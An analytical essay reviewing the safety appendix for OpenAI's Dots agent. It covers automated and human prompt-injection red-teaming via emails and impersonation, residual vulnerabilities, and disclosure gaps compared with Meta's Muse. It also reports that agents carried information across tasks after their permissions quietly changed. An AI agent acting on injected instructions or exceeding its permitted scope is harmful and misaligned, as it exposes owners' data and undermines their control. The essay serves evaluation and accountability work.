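In the first test, each run delivered 500 emails, of which GPT-Red had written 166. The 16,600 hostile emails across all runs weren't independent trials. A third of each inbox was hostile, so some attacks could have helped a dot recognize others, whereas a real attack might be the only one that month. The second test avoids this problem because the dot received each new version of the email without having seen the earlier ones. GPT-Red made 2,638 attempts and had information about the dot's confirmation policy and tools, so the test is demanding by the standards of earlier cards.

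Human testers from inside and outside OpenAI had more success. They attacked Dots through email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, often by impersonating coworkers or online services. Many attacks failed, including every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail one, but the testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, retested selected scenarios and reported that the changes had worked "in the scenarios we tested".

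OpenAI also acknowledged that known vulnerabilities remained, but judged the launch "appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them". It said the attacks usually needed a lot of setup, were often hard to reproduce, and depended on either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several surfaces.

Human testers broke Dots in ways that GPT-Red did not in thousands of attempts. The automated tests covered only email, while some of the human attacks combined surfaces, which probably explains much of the difference. The human testers' success is a good reason not to take the 84% against 13% result as a sign that they are unnecessary.

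OpenAI's argument for launching is reasonable up to a point, since an attack that rarely works and takes days to prepare is a poor way to steal from strangers. I'd put less weight on the point about permissive instructions, because OpenAI advertises Dots as agents "built to handle everything", and many owners will tell them to act without asking. OpenAI did test a dot that had been told never to ask permission, and the revised policy held up in those scenarios. It didn't publish how many testers took part, how many hours they worked, how many attacks succeeded or how many vulnerabilities were still open.

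### What only a product test could find

Some of the most useful results in the appendix came from tests without an attacker. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks in one lasting environment and often changed what the agent was allowed to do between tasks without telling it. OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten tasks in between. There were no severe violations.

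A dot that works for its owner for months will do far more than a dozen tasks, and two data points are too few to show whether the rate keeps climbing. Giving the model explicit limits on how much to reason reduced the problem in the longer series, but a test that starts each task afresh, as most tests in model cards do, would not have detected it.

The product's own instructions could also make the agent safer. OpenAI placed its models near a simulated message board full of improper requests, and Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs in the main test. It never did so in the Dots configuration, probably because the Dots policy restricts contact with outside agents. Neither version obeyed the board's instructions. Applying the model's results to Dots would therefore overstate the risk in this test and might understate it on the long series of tasks.

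On 9 September, OpenAI had added a warning to the main card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". That warning also applies to the zeros for Dots.

### Wider release, and Meta's Muse

On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. The Astra card's change log has one entry about Dots, from the September launch, but OpenAI may have published newer results elsewhere.

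Two changes by December would justify an update. First, a cheaper plan brings in more people, whose accounts are more varied and whose instructions are less careful than the testers' synthetic workspaces could represent. Second, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, while the appendix describes Dots running on GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI has moved Dots to the newer model, the September figures are for an earlier configuration, and the drop in jailbreak resistance that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 would be a reason to test again.

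Meta's Muse competes with Dots and also acts through accounts that its users connect. A customer choosing between them would want the same information about both, including which accounts the testers connected and what the agent could do without asking the user. Anthropic's Gray Swan score for Meta's Muse Spark came from testing the model through a public service, with no mailbox connected. Readers cannot infer from it how well the Muse agent protects its users, or what Meta has tested and disclosed about the agent.
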